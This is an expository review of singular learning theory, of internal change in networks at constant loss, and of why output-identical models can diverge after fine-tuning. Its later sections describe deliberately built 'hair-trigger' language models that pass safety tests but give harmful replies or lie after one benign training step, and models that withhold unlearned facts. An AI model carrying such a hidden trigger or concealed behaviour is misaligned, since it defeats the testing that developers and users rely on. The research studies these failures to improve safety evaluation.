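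As the table shows, the valley and the crossing have the same learning coefficient and differ only in multiplicity. A coefficient below $d/2$ therefore indicates degeneracy but not necessarily a crossing, since symmetry alone can put the coefficient below that value. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) proves that in polynomial networks, at suitably well-behaved points, the coefficient is half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the symmetries, and the multiplicity is one. For example, the network $f(x) = abx$ with target $6x$ has two weights and one continuous symmetry, so its coefficient is 1/2.

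### One function, two learning coefficients

The two-neuron tanh network has four weights, so its coefficient would be 2 if it were regular. It has no continuous symmetries, so subtracting their dimension from the number of weights would still give 2. If all four weights can vary, we can consider two ways of computing tanh(x) exactly.

In the first, the weights are $(a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2) = (1, 1, 0, 2)$, so neuron 1 produces all the output. Neuron 2's incoming weight $b_2$ can change without affecting the output. Changing any of the other three weights causes an error proportional to the change, and the three errors can't cancel. The loss therefore behaves like a sum of three squares, which gives a coefficient of 3/2.

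In the second, the neurons share the work equally, with weights (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1). There are again four independent directions.

- Moving outgoing weight from one neuron to the other costs nothing.
- Raising both outgoing weights causes an error in proportion to the change, which contributes 1/2 to the coefficient.
- Raising both incoming weights does the same and contributes another 1/2.
- Raising one incoming weight and lowering the other causes two errors that almost cancel. If the incoming weights become 1.1 and 0.9, the output at x = 1 is wrong by 0.003, compared with 0.039 if both become 1.1. The remaining error grows with the square of the change, so the loss grows with the fourth power. This contributes only 1/4.

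The total is 5/4. These two networks give the same output on every input, yet they have different learning coefficients.

Swaps and rescalings can't produce this difference in the coefficient. Lau and colleagues prove that the coefficient stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of the weights that preserves the loss. A ReLU neuron with weights of 2 and 3 therefore has the same coefficient as its copy with weights of 20 and 0.3. Because the idle solution and the shared one have different coefficients, no smooth symmetry can turn one into the other. The loss has a different geometry around each solution because they organise the same computation differently.

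This example is the best case for the idea that geometry can reveal what outputs cannot, but it is very small, with an exact target and a coefficient that can be calculated by hand. In real models, researchers have to estimate the coefficient by perturbing the weights and measuring how much the loss rises. A different coefficient also doesn't make the shared solution any more or less safe than the idle one.

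### Trading accuracy against simplicity

The learning coefficient also determines, together with the loss, which solutions a Bayesian learner favours. Take a small region of weights around a minimum, where the average loss is $\ell$ and the learning coefficient is $\lambda$. After $n$ examples, weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ have lost nearly all their probability. The volume that survives is roughly $n^{-\lambda}$. The weights in it fit the data with a likelihood of about $e^{-n\ell}$. Multiplying the two and taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's formula for the region's free energy,

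$$F \approx n\ell + \lambda\log n.$$

Regions with lower free energy have more posterior probability. The first term of the free energy penalizes inaccuracy, and the second penalizes complexity.

Suppose there are two competing solutions. One is simple and slightly inaccurate, with loss $\ell_s$ and coefficient $\lambda_s$. The other is accurate but complex, with loss $\ell_c$ and coefficient $\lambda_c$. The simple one has the lower free energy when

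$$n\ell_s + \lambda_s\log n < n\ell_c + \lambda_c\log n.$$

Collecting the losses on one side and the coefficients on the other gives

$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\lambda_c - \lambda_s}{\ell_s - \ell_c}.$$

The left side grows with the amount of data, so the simple solution is more probable at first and the accurate one is more probable later. If the coefficients differ by 5 and the losses by 0.01, the right side is 500, and the switch comes near $n$ = 4,170. The switch is quite sudden, with odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of the simple solution at 4,000 examples and over 1,600 to 1 in favour of the accurate one at 5,000.

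These numbers leave out the smaller terms in the formula. If such a term favoured the simple solution by 5, the switch would move to about 4,700 examples. Murfet told Filan that in a small network he had studied, the constant term, which includes the effect of the prior, was large enough to matter at the amounts of data used in the experiments.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the inequality to AI safety. They suppose that the developers wanted the complex solution and that the simple one is a misaligned shortcut. Even if the training data specify the right behaviour perfectly, a Bayesian learner with too few examples would favour the shortcut.

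The worry is reasonable, but it concerns a change that does affect the model's outputs. The two solutions have different losses, so they must give different probabilities on some inputs from the training distribution. A large enough sample from that distribution could in principle reveal the 0.01 difference in loss, although a test that only counts harmful replies might not.

When two solutions have exactly the same loss, only the complexity penalty separates them. In the tanh network, the posterior odds of a region around the shared solution over a region around the idle one grow in proportion to $n^{1/4}$, so they double each time the data increase 16-fold. A Bayesian learner can therefore keep shifting probability from one implementation to another even though both already compute the right function.

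### Bayesian learning is not gradient descent

Watanabe proved his formula for Bayesian learners, but nobody trains large language models that way. A Bayesian learner considers every possible setting of the weights at once. Gradient descent, the ordinary training method, follows a single path from a random starting point, and that path may never come near a solution with high posterior probability. Also, $n$ in the formula counts examples, not training steps.

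Levine lists the connection between Bayesian learning and ordinary training as an open problem. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but its relation to ordinary training as conjectural. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one, much as a Bayesian learner would. This resemblance in a few systems makes the conjecture more plausible but doesn't prove it.

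Murfet's fallback position, he told Filan, is that the learning coefficient describes how the loss responds when the weights move, which makes sense whether or not training resembles Bayesian learning. I think he's right, but the fallback gives up a lot. We can still use the coefficient to describe a trained model, but no longer to predict which model training will produce.

Even for a true Bayesian learner, the theory concerns accuracy on data from the same source as the training data. As Levine notes, it does not guarantee that the favoured solution is the one the developers intended rather than a shortcut that fails on other data.

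### When does equal loss mean equal behaviour?

All these results describe the geometry of the population loss, which cannot be observed and depends on the data distribution as well as the network. Suppose the only input that ever occurs is x = 1. The tanh network then has four weights but only one output to match. Near a typical solution, the loss is a single square, so the coefficient falls to 1/2 and the weights can move in three directions without changing the loss. Most of these movements change the function at other inputs. For example, 0.79 tanh(2x) agrees with tanh(x) to three decimal places at x = 1, but at x = 3 it gives 0.79 instead of 0.995. A low coefficient can therefore result from a narrow set of data as well as from freedom to change the weights without changing the function.

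Models with equal loss can also behave differently on the data distribution. For example, a straight line is a regular model, and we can scale its inputs so that its excess loss is the squared error in the slope plus the squared error in the height. The lines with an excess loss of 0.01 then form a circle of radius 0.1 in weight space, which includes one line that is too steep by 0.1 and, opposite it, one that is too shallow by 0.1. Moving around the circle changes the predictions but not the loss. Practically any model with two or more weights can move through weight space in this way without changing its loss, so this alone isn't evidence that a model can change internally without changing its behaviour.

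The exception, as mentioned earlier, is the very bottom of the landscape when some setting of the weights matches the true probabilities exactly. The reason is that the population loss can then be written as

$$L(w) = L_{\min} + K(w),$$

where $K(w)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two agree on practically everything the distribution produces.

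This argument fails if the model can't represent the true probabilities. For example, a model of a fair coin might only be able to predict heads with a probability of 40% or 60%. These predictions differ but are equally good, since both have an average loss of 0.714, compared with 0.693 for the correct one. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020) treats such cases separately from those in which all the best weights give the same probabilities, and derives a free energy formula whose terms are different.

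Lau and colleagues make the same point about their own method. The theory usually assumes that all the optimal weights give the same probabilities. This is automatically true when researchers generate the training labels with a network of the kind they are studying. Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

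## Do models change internally during training while their performance stays constant?

Many different settings of the weights can give the same outputs, but training may never move a model from one such setting to another. To find out, researchers have to save a model at several points in training and compare both its internals and its behaviour. Most have compared points where the model has the same accuracy or loss, which is a weaker condition than having the same outputs.

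Like equal loss, equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal outputs. Suppose a model that recognises handwritten digits gives the right answer a probability of 60% for every image early in training, and 99% later. Its accuracy is 100% both times, but all its outputs have changed and its loss has fallen from 0.51 to 0.01.

### Circuits that change size at constant accuracy

The 30 recurrent networks that He and colleagues trained to track odd and even all reached 100% accuracy, although some needed two neurons to carry the answer and others three or four. These were separate networks. The researchers also followed individual networks through training, saving the weights every 100 steps, and in ten of them the count changed while accuracy stayed about the same. In one network it fell from four neurons to three between steps 100 and 200. That network got 63 of the 64 possible six-digit sequences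 right at step 100, and all 64 by the time the count changed. (The researchers located the change on a straight line between the two saved settings, so the real network may have taken another route.)

The count can fall without the mechanism changing. A set of neurons counts as enough only if the output follows their copied activations more than 90% of the time, and in this experiment the researchers drew each output at random from the network's probabilities. If the network became more confident, the success rate for the same three neurons could rise from 88% to 92%, which would lower the count. Confidence may well have been rising early in training.

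The language model experiments avoid this problem because an intervention counts as a success whenever the model gives the right name a higher probability than the other name, however small the difference. The task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researchers ran the model on a second prompt in which Mary was the giver, copied the outputs of a few attention heads at the last word into the first run, and checked whether the model switched its answer from Mary to John. They did this for OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, and for five models of the same design that Stanford researchers had trained in the same way but with different random seeds.

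| Model | Accuracy | Success of best pair of heads | Success of best three | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

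At a threshold of 90%, all five Stanford models need two heads, and the number differs only at 95%. In four of the five, the two heads are in the same two layers across models, and a head's position within its layer is arbitrary because heads can swap places. GPT-2 small is more clearly different, but OpenAI trained it separately, so we can't attribute the difference to the seed.

The seed 21 model comes closest here to changing over time, during the second half of its training. Its best pair of heads had a success rate of 95.8% after 200,000 steps, then 93.7%, 94.4% and 94.0% at the next three checkpoints, and 96.3% at the end, after 400,000 steps. With a 95% threshold, the circuit therefore goes from two heads to three and back to two, but with a 90% threshold it has two heads throughout.

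The initial drop of 2.1 percentage points amounts to about 43 of the 2,048 prompt pairs. Accuracy also varied slightly, from 98.5% to 99.2%, a range of about 29 prompts out of 4,096. I see this as a modest shift in how much two heads contribute, in a model whose behaviour also shifted slightly. He and colleagues themselves note that a quantity defined by a threshold can jump when the underlying value has hardly changed.

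### Does a model keep traces of how it was trained?

Another way to look for hidden differences is to train two copies of a model differently at first and then identically. Mutlu (2026) did this with small image networks and the MNIST digits in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*. Both networks in a pair began with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits for 10,000 updates, with the same images in the same order.

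Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this standard. He compared the networks' hidden layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of whether two networks represent the same inputs as similar to each other. His history score is one minus the average CKA over two layers, so zero means full agreement. The matched pairs' scores averaged 0.139 and ranged from 0.103 to 0.212.

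They also gave different answers on 3.06% of images, which is large compared with the number of mistakes. At the end of the 10,000 updates, the two groups of networks had average error rates of 1.40% and 1.52%, and the members of a pair disagreed on 2.74% of images. Two networks can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong, so on the same images they could disagree on at most 2.92%, the sum of the two error rates. The networks in each pair must therefore have been making almost entirely different mistakes, so their behaviour differed even though their accuracies were similar.

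Longer training didn't remove the difference. In five pairs that Mutlu trained for 50,000 updates, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 and 0.190 at the end. He doesn't claim that it was growing, because five pairs are too few to tell. The difference also didn't depend on splitting up the digits. Five pairs that saw upright and sideways digits in opposite orders all reached matching accuracy, at which point their mean score was 0.162 and they disagreed on 3.17% of images. When he replaced ReLU with a variant that never switches off completely, the score after 50,000 updates was 0.115 instead of 0.155, and disagreement was 1.44% instead of 2.56%. One possible reason is that a neuron that has switched off gets no signal from training, so it tends to stay as its earlier training left it.

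The two hidden layers held much the same information. Mutlu froze the networks and trained a new output layer on each. With 500 labelled images per digit, the new layers had accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. With 50 images per digit, the new layers were 0.58 points more accurate on the networks that had learned 0 to 4 first. The arrangement of the information therefore affected how easily a new layer could learn from a few examples.

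This may not be a difference of mechanism, for two reasons. CKA is unaffected by swapping neurons or rotating the hidden layer, but it does change when individual neurons are rescaled, and rescaling a ReLU neuron can leave every output the same. Mutlu also reports no comparison with pairs that saw the tasks in the same order but in different random batches. Those pairs might differ just as much, and then the score would measure how sensitive training is to small disturbances rather than a lasting effect of task order.

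### Drift at constant loss

Neuroscientists call it representational drift when individual neurons in an animal's brain change what they respond to over days or weeks, even though the animal's surroundings and behaviour stay much the same. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, looked for drift in an artificial network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The network learned to predict what an animal running along a corridor would see next. They added a little random noise to the weights at every step and kept training long after the loss had stopped falling.

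The loss stayed roughly level, but the hidden layer kept changing. More and more neurons stopped responding to anything in the corridor, while the remaining ones responded to more specific places. Ratzon and colleagues ran 1,151 simulations with various tasks and training methods. In nearly all of them, the loss fell quickly, and then the network moved slowly through low-loss solutions in a consistent direction. Once the network stopped getting sparser, neurons still changed their preferred places, but the overall statistics stayed constant. Recordings from four laboratories showed a similar trend in the rodent hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, with fewer active cells and more spatial information per cell.

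We can see where the direction comes from in the crossing loss, $x^2y^2$, which Ratzon and colleagues also use as their example. Every point with $y = 0$ has zero loss. Suppose the network is at $x = 3$ and noise pushes $y$ from 0 to 0.1. The gradient is

$$\left(2xy^2,\ 2x^2y\right) = (0.06,\ 1.8).$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, the next step moves $y$ from 0.1 back to 0.082 and $x$ from 3 to 2.9994. If the noise had pushed $y$ to −0.1 instead, $x$ would have moved by the same amount in the same direction, because the change in $x$ depends on $y^2$. The small sideways pushes cancel out over time, but the changes in $x$ add up, so the network moves slowly along the line of solutions towards the crossing, where the landscape is flatter. In the corridor network, flatter solutions have more silent neurons, because small changes to a silent neuron's weights have no effect.

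Without added noise, ordinary gradient descent stopped changing the network once the loss had converged, but two other popular training methods, Adam and RMSprop, still produced the drift. This makes it more plausible that similar drift happens in larger networks, because developers commonly train language models with Adam or a close variant.

Constant loss is better evidence of unchanged outputs here than usual, because the loss was low. If two networks each have a mean squared error of 0.0001 on the same targets, their outputs typically differ from the targets by 0.01, and so from each other by at most about 0.02. A language model's loss stays well above zero because the next word can't be predicted with certainty, so two language models with the same loss may differ much more. Even for the corridor network, the low loss constrains outputs only in the corridor. A neuron that is silent there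 might respond to something unfamiliar, and Ratzon and colleagues say that new inputs could distinguish two networks that otherwise look identical.

Later work on drift shows how much adjustment may be needed to keep outputs steady. In the simulations from *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, performance held up because the output weights kept adapting to changes in the hidden layer. When the researchers froze the output weights and let the hidden weights drift at random, the error rose considerably. In *Stability through plasticity*, the researchers only let the weights drift in directions that don't affect the output layer. Performance is therefore perfect by design, as in Braun and colleagues' random walk through solutions of a linear network, so the method can show what drift would do but not whether training causes it. Noisy learning is also only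 one candidate explanation for drift in the brain. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* lists others, including a proposal that drift is unavoidable because storing new memories keeps overwriting old connections.

### Low-loss paths between different mechanisms

Drift usually changes a network gradually. Researchers had earlier studied whether networks with clearly different mechanisms are connected by a path of parameter values along which the loss stays low. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs of objects such as planes and cats. They trained another on photographs with a small added box whose position indicated the correct answer, and this second network learned to use the box.

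When the researchers moved in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's, the loss rose in the middle, even after they had reordered the neurons to match as well as possible. They avoided this rise by curving the path and adjusting its midpoint to keep the loss low. They also argue that such a path always exists if the networks have enough spare weights.

This result is weaker than it may sound. "Without a barrier" means that the loss along the path never rises above what one would get by interpolating between the losses at its two ends, so the loss can still vary. The path depends on which images the researchers used to find it, and no training run followed it. The networks at its two ends are also different functions. When the box moves, the accuracy of the network that relied on it falls sharply, while the other network's accuracy stays the same. The two networks have to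 be different functions because Lubana and colleagues define two networks as having the same mechanism when the same alterations to the input leave their performance unaffected. Under that definition, networks that agree on every possible input cannot differ in mechanism.

They also found the reverse, where further training changes a network's behaviour but leaves the old mechanism in place. They took networks that had trained on data in which 60% of the images contained the box, and fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without it. One version then classified 75.7% of box-free images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 23.6% when they put the box in a random place. When they kept the box and replaced the photograph, the network still gave the answer indicated by the box 83.4% of the time.

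### Stages that the loss curve barely shows

A language model's loss usually falls smoothly during training, so the loss curve alone may not show whether the model is developing in distinct stages. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues looked inside a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and about three million weights as it trained. They used estimates of the local learning coefficient to divide training into stages, then separately checked what the model was doing in each.

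The model first learned which words tend to follow which, then common phrases, and then how to use repetition in the text. If the name "Ada Moss" has already appeared, the model can predict "Moss" the next time it comes to "Ada". This takes two kinds of attention head. A head in the first layer records, at each position, which word came just before. A head in the second layer, called an induction head, finds a position whose recorded word matches the current word, and copies the word at that position. When the current word is "Ada", it finds and copies "Moss", because the word recorded there is "Ada".

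The first kind of head formed before the second. It was half of a mechanism whose main benefit came later, so an observer with only the loss curve would have had little reason to notice it forming. But the loss was falling throughout, and once the induction heads worked, the model gave different predictions for repeated names. These stages are easy to miss in an average, but a tester who knew to try repeated names could have detected the important one from the model's outputs.

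Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues describe a more worrying sequence in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). They trained small transformers to predict the next output in a list of inputs and outputs, where each list followed a hidden linear rule with some noise. A model can do this well in two ways. The general way is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the rule from the examples and works for any linear rule. The specialised way is to memorise the rules that occur in training and work out which one fits the examples best.

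For instance, suppose the training rules multiply the input by −1, 0.5 or 2. Given plenty of examples of the rule that multiplies by 2, both methods predict about 20 for an input of 10. If the examples instead follow a new rule that multiplies by 1.2, the general method predicts about 12. The specialised method uses the nearest training rule, 0.5, and predicts 5.

When the number of different rules in training was intermediate, the transformers first came close to the general solution and later moved to the specialised one. The specialised solution is slightly more accurate on the training rules, because it needs fewer examples to identify them, but it is more complex. Carroll and colleagues explain this sequence by the trade-off between loss and complexity in the free energy formula.

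For safety, this seems to me the most instructive of the training experiments. A developer who tested the model only on training rules would have seen a small improvement while the model was losing an ability. But its input-output behaviour was changing, and a test with a few new rules would have revealed the change.

### Why grokking is a different case

People often cite grokking as an example of hidden change. Power, Burda and colleagues named it in 2022, after finding small networks that learned their training examples perfectly, failed on other examples for a long time, and then quite suddenly got those right too.

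In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens in one such network. The network learned addition modulo 113, where the sum starts again from zero at 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113²) possible questions and soon memorised their answers. It then gradually built a general method, which treats numbers as angles and adds them by rotation, like adding hours on a clock face. Finally, weight decay (a training rule that keeps shrinking all the weights) removed the memorised answers, and the network began to get the other 70% right.

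During grokking, the training score stays flat while the model's answers to questions outside the training set go from almost always wrong to almost always right. Any ordinary test on new examples reveals this change.

The middle of the process is more relevant. For thousands of passes through the training data, the loss hardly changed on either the training questions or the rest, which together make up every possible question. Meanwhile, the network came to rely on the general method even for questions it had memorised, because removing that method's contribution from the outputs increasingly damaged the training score. This is evidence that one mechanism was taking over from another while the average loss stayed flat, though the probabilities of individual answers may have changed.

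### Has anyone seen every output stay the same?

In these experiments, no model changed internally during an ordinary training run while its performance stayed exactly constant. The exact cases are all constructed: the tanh network that swaps its neurons, the walks through linear solutions, and the pair of noisy networks whose outputs match at one delay.

In practice, we should expect internal changes during training to come with small changes in behaviour, which may be too small or too scattered for a test to detect. Training moves weights mainly by following the gradient of the loss, which is zero at an exact minimum. Noise can move the weights further, but it also changes the outputs slightly. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, weight decay can shrink its incoming weights without affecting the output. But weight decay also shrinks useful weights, which changes the outputs.

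In at least one case, it would be easy to measure how small the output changes are. The recurrent networks of He and colleagues have only 64 possible inputs of the length they were trained on, so someone could record all 64 output probabilities at each checkpoint and see how much they change when the circuit changes size.

For larger models the evidence is thinner. A study by He and colleagues examined finished models with up to 7.6 billion weights, and found that in one family, models of different sizes recalled capital cities almost perfectly with either two or three heads. The study did not track how the models changed during training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed models with up to 2.8 billion weights through training in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They found that different heads could take over a job as training went on, while the overall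 algorithm stayed the same. This is a fairly mild internal change, and some evidence against the idea that models often switch to a new algorithm once they can do a task. But the study covered a few simple tasks in models far smaller than today's largest, which Murfet says are not well understood in this respect.

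## If two models agree on every input, can the difference inside them still matter?

Suppose a developer keeps two versions of a chatbot whose weights differ but whose output probabilities match on every possible input. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules) works equally well on both. A chatbot can help or harm people only through its outputs, and talking to the two versions would give no one a reason to prefer either. The difference between them therefore seems to have no practical importance.

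This objection is correct as long as the model runs with its weights unchanged. But people rarely leave the weights unchanged. A developer fine-tunes the model to fix complaints, a customer fine-tunes it again on company documents, and an engineer rounds its weights to fit it on cheaper hardware. Each of these operations acts on the weights, which differ between the two versions.

### What a single training step can do

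Suppose two networks have the form $a_1\tanh(b_1x) + a_2\tanh(b_2x)$, with $a_1 = b_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 0$, so neuron 1 alone produces the output, $\tanh(x)$. The networks differ only in $b_2$, which is 0 in one and 3 in the other. Each is trained for one step on a single example whose input and correct output are both 1, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 1.

Both networks initially output 0.762 on this example, an error of −0.238. The step changes neuron 1 identically in both, raising $a_1$ to 1.182 and $b_1$ to 1.100. For neuron 2, the gradient with respect to $a_2$ is the error times $\tanh(b_2)$. In the network with $b_2 = 0$, this gradient is zero, so $a_2$ stays at zero. In the network with $b_2 = 3$, it is −0.238 × 0.995, or −0.237, so $a_2$ rises to 0.237 and neuron 2 starts to contribute to the output.

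| | Network with $b_2 = 0$ | Network with $b_2 = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 0.2 before the step | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| Output at x = 0.2 after the step | 0.256 | 0.383 |
| Output at x = 1 before the step | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| Output at x = 1 after the step | 0.946 | 1.182 |

A step size of 1 is large, but even for very small steps, the output at 0.2 moves about 3.3 times as far in the network with $b_2 = 3$. The networks also differ in what they can learn later. With $b_2 = 0$, both of neuron 2's weights have zero gradient, so plain gradient descent will never change them, and the network will behave like a one-neuron network however long it trains.

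Even rescaling a neuron, which leaves its mechanism unchanged, affects how it learns. For a small training step, the change in a ReLU neuron's output is proportional to the sum of its squared weights. That sum is 13 for weights of 2 and 3, but about 400 for the equivalent weights of 20 and 0.3, so the same example changes the rescaled neuron's output about 31 times as much. Swapping two neurons doesn't affect training, because each keeps its own weights and gradients.

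### The theorem on post-update alignment

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, turned this observation into a theorem about safety testing. They start with a set $\mathcal{O}$ of forbidden pairs, each made up of an input and an output that the model must not give for it. One pair might be a request for bomb-making instructions and a reply that supplies them. A model is statically aligned if

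$$f_w(x) \neq y \quad \text{for every } (x, y) \in \mathcal{O}.$$

Now let someone update the model with one step of gradient descent on a dataset $\mathcal{V}$, which gives new weights

$$w^{+} = w - \alpha\nabla L(w; \mathcal{V}).$$

The model is post-update aligned with respect to $\mathcal{V}$ if it still avoids every forbidden pair after this step, for every step size $\alpha$. A step size of zero leaves the model unchanged, so a post-update aligned model is also statically aligned.

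The theorem has two parts. First, static alignment doesn't imply post-update alignment, whatever the forbidden pairs and update data. Second, no black-box test can certify post-update alignment, even with unlimited queries. The second part follows from the existence of two models with identical outputs, only one of which stays aligned after the update. A test based only on outputs must give both models the same result, so it is wrong about one of them.

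To build such a pair, the researchers use the matrix change that leaves a two-layer linear network's output unchanged. They replace $W_1$ by $A^{-1}W_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2A$, then look for a matrix $A$ that makes the next training step go wrong. For example, suppose a network has to add two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In the plain version, one hidden neuron copies $x_1$, the other copies $x_2$, and the output is their sum. In the rigged version, the hidden neurons compute $x_1 - 50x_2$ and $51x_2$, which also add up to $x_1 + x_2$, so the two versions agree on every input.

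In both versions, one training step on the input (1, 0), with a target of 2, the same loss as before and a step size of 0.1, raises the first neuron's outgoing weight from 1 to 1.1 and adds 0.1 to both incoming weights from $x_1$. The plain version now computes $1.31x_1 + x_2$ and the rigged one $1.31x_1 - 4x_2$. Both give 1.31 on the training example, so the update seems to have gone equally well. But on the input (1, 1), where both used to give 2, the plain version gives 2.31 and the rigged one −2.69. The rigged version's two contributions from $x_2$ used to be $-50x_2$ and $51x_2$, which add up to $x_2$, but the step changed the first to $-55x_2$. If we replace 50 with $k$ and 51 with $k+1$, the output at (1, 1) after the step is $2.31 - 0.1k$, which can be made any number by choosing $k$.

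The general formula for the output at a chosen input $x_0$ after one step of size $\eta$ is

$$f^{+}(x_0) = f(x_0) - \eta\,(\bar{x}^\top x_0)\,W_2SW_2^\top - \eta\,\bar{x}^\top W_1^\top S^{-1}W_1x_0 + c,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on it, and $c$ doesn't depend on $A$. The matrix $A$ enters only through $S = AA^\top$. If $A$ is a rotation, $S$ is the identity matrix and the rotated network responds to the step exactly as the original does. Other choices of $A$ can push the output at $x_0$ up or down to any value.

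A second theorem shows that one step can release up to $h - 1$ forbidden pairs together from a hidden layer of $h$ neurons, according to Bakman and colleagues' short summary of their work. A layer of 1,000 neurons could therefore hide 999 pairs. The result holds under some technical conditions, mainly that the relevant inputs do not coincide in certain ways.

The most dramatic summary of the theorem overstates it. The construction changes only the last two layers, which are linear and produce a single number, while the rest of the network stays frozen. For every update, some twin goes wrong, but a different update may need a different twin, so the theorem doesn't imply that one model could be set to fail after every possible update. It also doesn't guarantee that the updated model is still useful for anything else.

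The definition of post-update alignment is also strict, because it covers every step size and a large enough step ruins almost any model. The proof doesn't rely on this, because it fixes the step size first and then finds the matrix.

### Language models that fail after one update

Bakman and colleagues tested whether something similar is possible in language models. They built versions of two models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, designed to pass safety tests and then fail them after a harmless-looking update. The update was a single training step on 32 everyday instructions with good answers. For the smaller model, Llama 3.2, the table gives the percentage of safe replies to a standard set of harmful requests.

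| Data for the single training step | Ordinary model | Deliberately fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| The 32 instructions it was built for | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| Other instructions from the same collection | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| Instructions from a different collection | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| School mathematics problems | 97.5% | 92.3% |

Behaviours other than safety could also be fragile without showing it. After the same kind of update, one fragile model's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 54.9% to 6.2% because it had started to lie. Another revealed information about fictitious authors that it had previously withheld. The models kept most of their other knowledge, so the update hadn't simply broken them. With more training on the original 32 instructions, the smaller model still gave safe replies to only 18.5% of the harmful requests after 200 steps.

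These models are not functionally equivalent to the ordinary ones, since their scores already differ slightly before the update. Bakman and colleagues concede that thorough enough testing might tell them apart, but argue that someone who knows a benchmark can prepare a model for it. That is a fair point about practical testing, but the theorem is about models that agree on every input, not just on a chosen set.

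To measure how much a model could hide, the researchers also had it conceal random sequences until an update. The number of sequences it could conceal rose roughly in proportion to the number of weights they allowed to change. They present this as evidence that larger models can hide more, but they took every measurement on the same 3-billion-weight model.

### How far do built models speak for ordinary ones?

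Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces models whose safety collapses after a single further training step. Their results are some evidence against it, since the ordinary version of Llama barely changed after any of the single steps. The other ordinary model, Mistral, dropped from 85.2% to 78.6% safe replies after the step on mathematics problems, a real decline but far from a collapse.

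A more general reason to doubt that hair triggers would arise is that they are very specific states. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers the argument that models will drift away from alignment because alignment is very specific. But misalignment that stays hidden from developers is specific too, so something would have to explain why models drift towards it. A hair trigger is even more specific, because it must stay hidden until the right kind of update arrives. In the addition example, it needed contributions of −50 and 51 that cancelled exactly. The work on linear networks showed that noise in the weights favours small hidden activations, so noisy training should tend to remove such arrangements. That inference is plausible for small networks but untested for large ones.

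Milder fragility is common, however, in models that nobody designed to fail. Bakman and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples removed a model's safety training, and one in which overfitting a model to ten benign examples did the same. But these studies didn't compare models that had behaved identically beforehand, so they don't show that a hidden internal difference was responsible. Every model with the same outputs might have been equally easy to corrupt.

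How worrying the theorem is therefore depends on where a model comes from. If fragile twins are rare among honestly trained models, passing a behavioural test is still decent evidence, though not proof, that a small update will do no great harm. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger can't rely on that rarity, because the stranger may have built a fragile twin on purpose.

### Never having learned and learning to withhold

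A less exotic example is unlearning, in which researchers train a finished model further to try to remove private or dangerous knowledge. A model that has never encountered a fact and one that has learned to withhold it will both fail a quiz about it, but they may respond very differently when someone tries to teach them the fact.

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, set up this comparison with invented facts. He taught two small language models which of 12 cities each of a set of fictional people was born in, and later tried to make the models forget 48 of those people. For comparison, he trained other copies that had never seen the 48. He also made copies that were certain to have kept the information, by freezing the lower layers, which had learned to encode the cities, and training only the upper layers to stop giving the answers.

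Kaleem scored each measure by how well it separated models that withheld the facts from a model that had never learned them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Answers to the questions scored between 0.52 and 0.55, and answers to reworded questions between 0.51 and 0.58. He then fine-tuned the models on half of the forgotten people and tested them on the other half. The cities were unrelated, so learning one person's birthplace gives no clue to another's. Yet the withholding models improved more than the model that had never learned the facts, and measuring this improvement gave scores between 0.65 and 0.80.

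The models were only test-equivalent, because their full probabilities differed. The version of GPT-2 that had never learned the facts typically gave the correct city a probability of about 1 in 8,000. In one version that had learned to withhold them, the figure was around 1 in $10^{20}$. A probability that low suggests that the model had learned the fact, but a tester who saw only the chosen answers could not notice it. The experiment covers small models and single-word facts, and Kaleem ran the relearning test against only one never-taught model.

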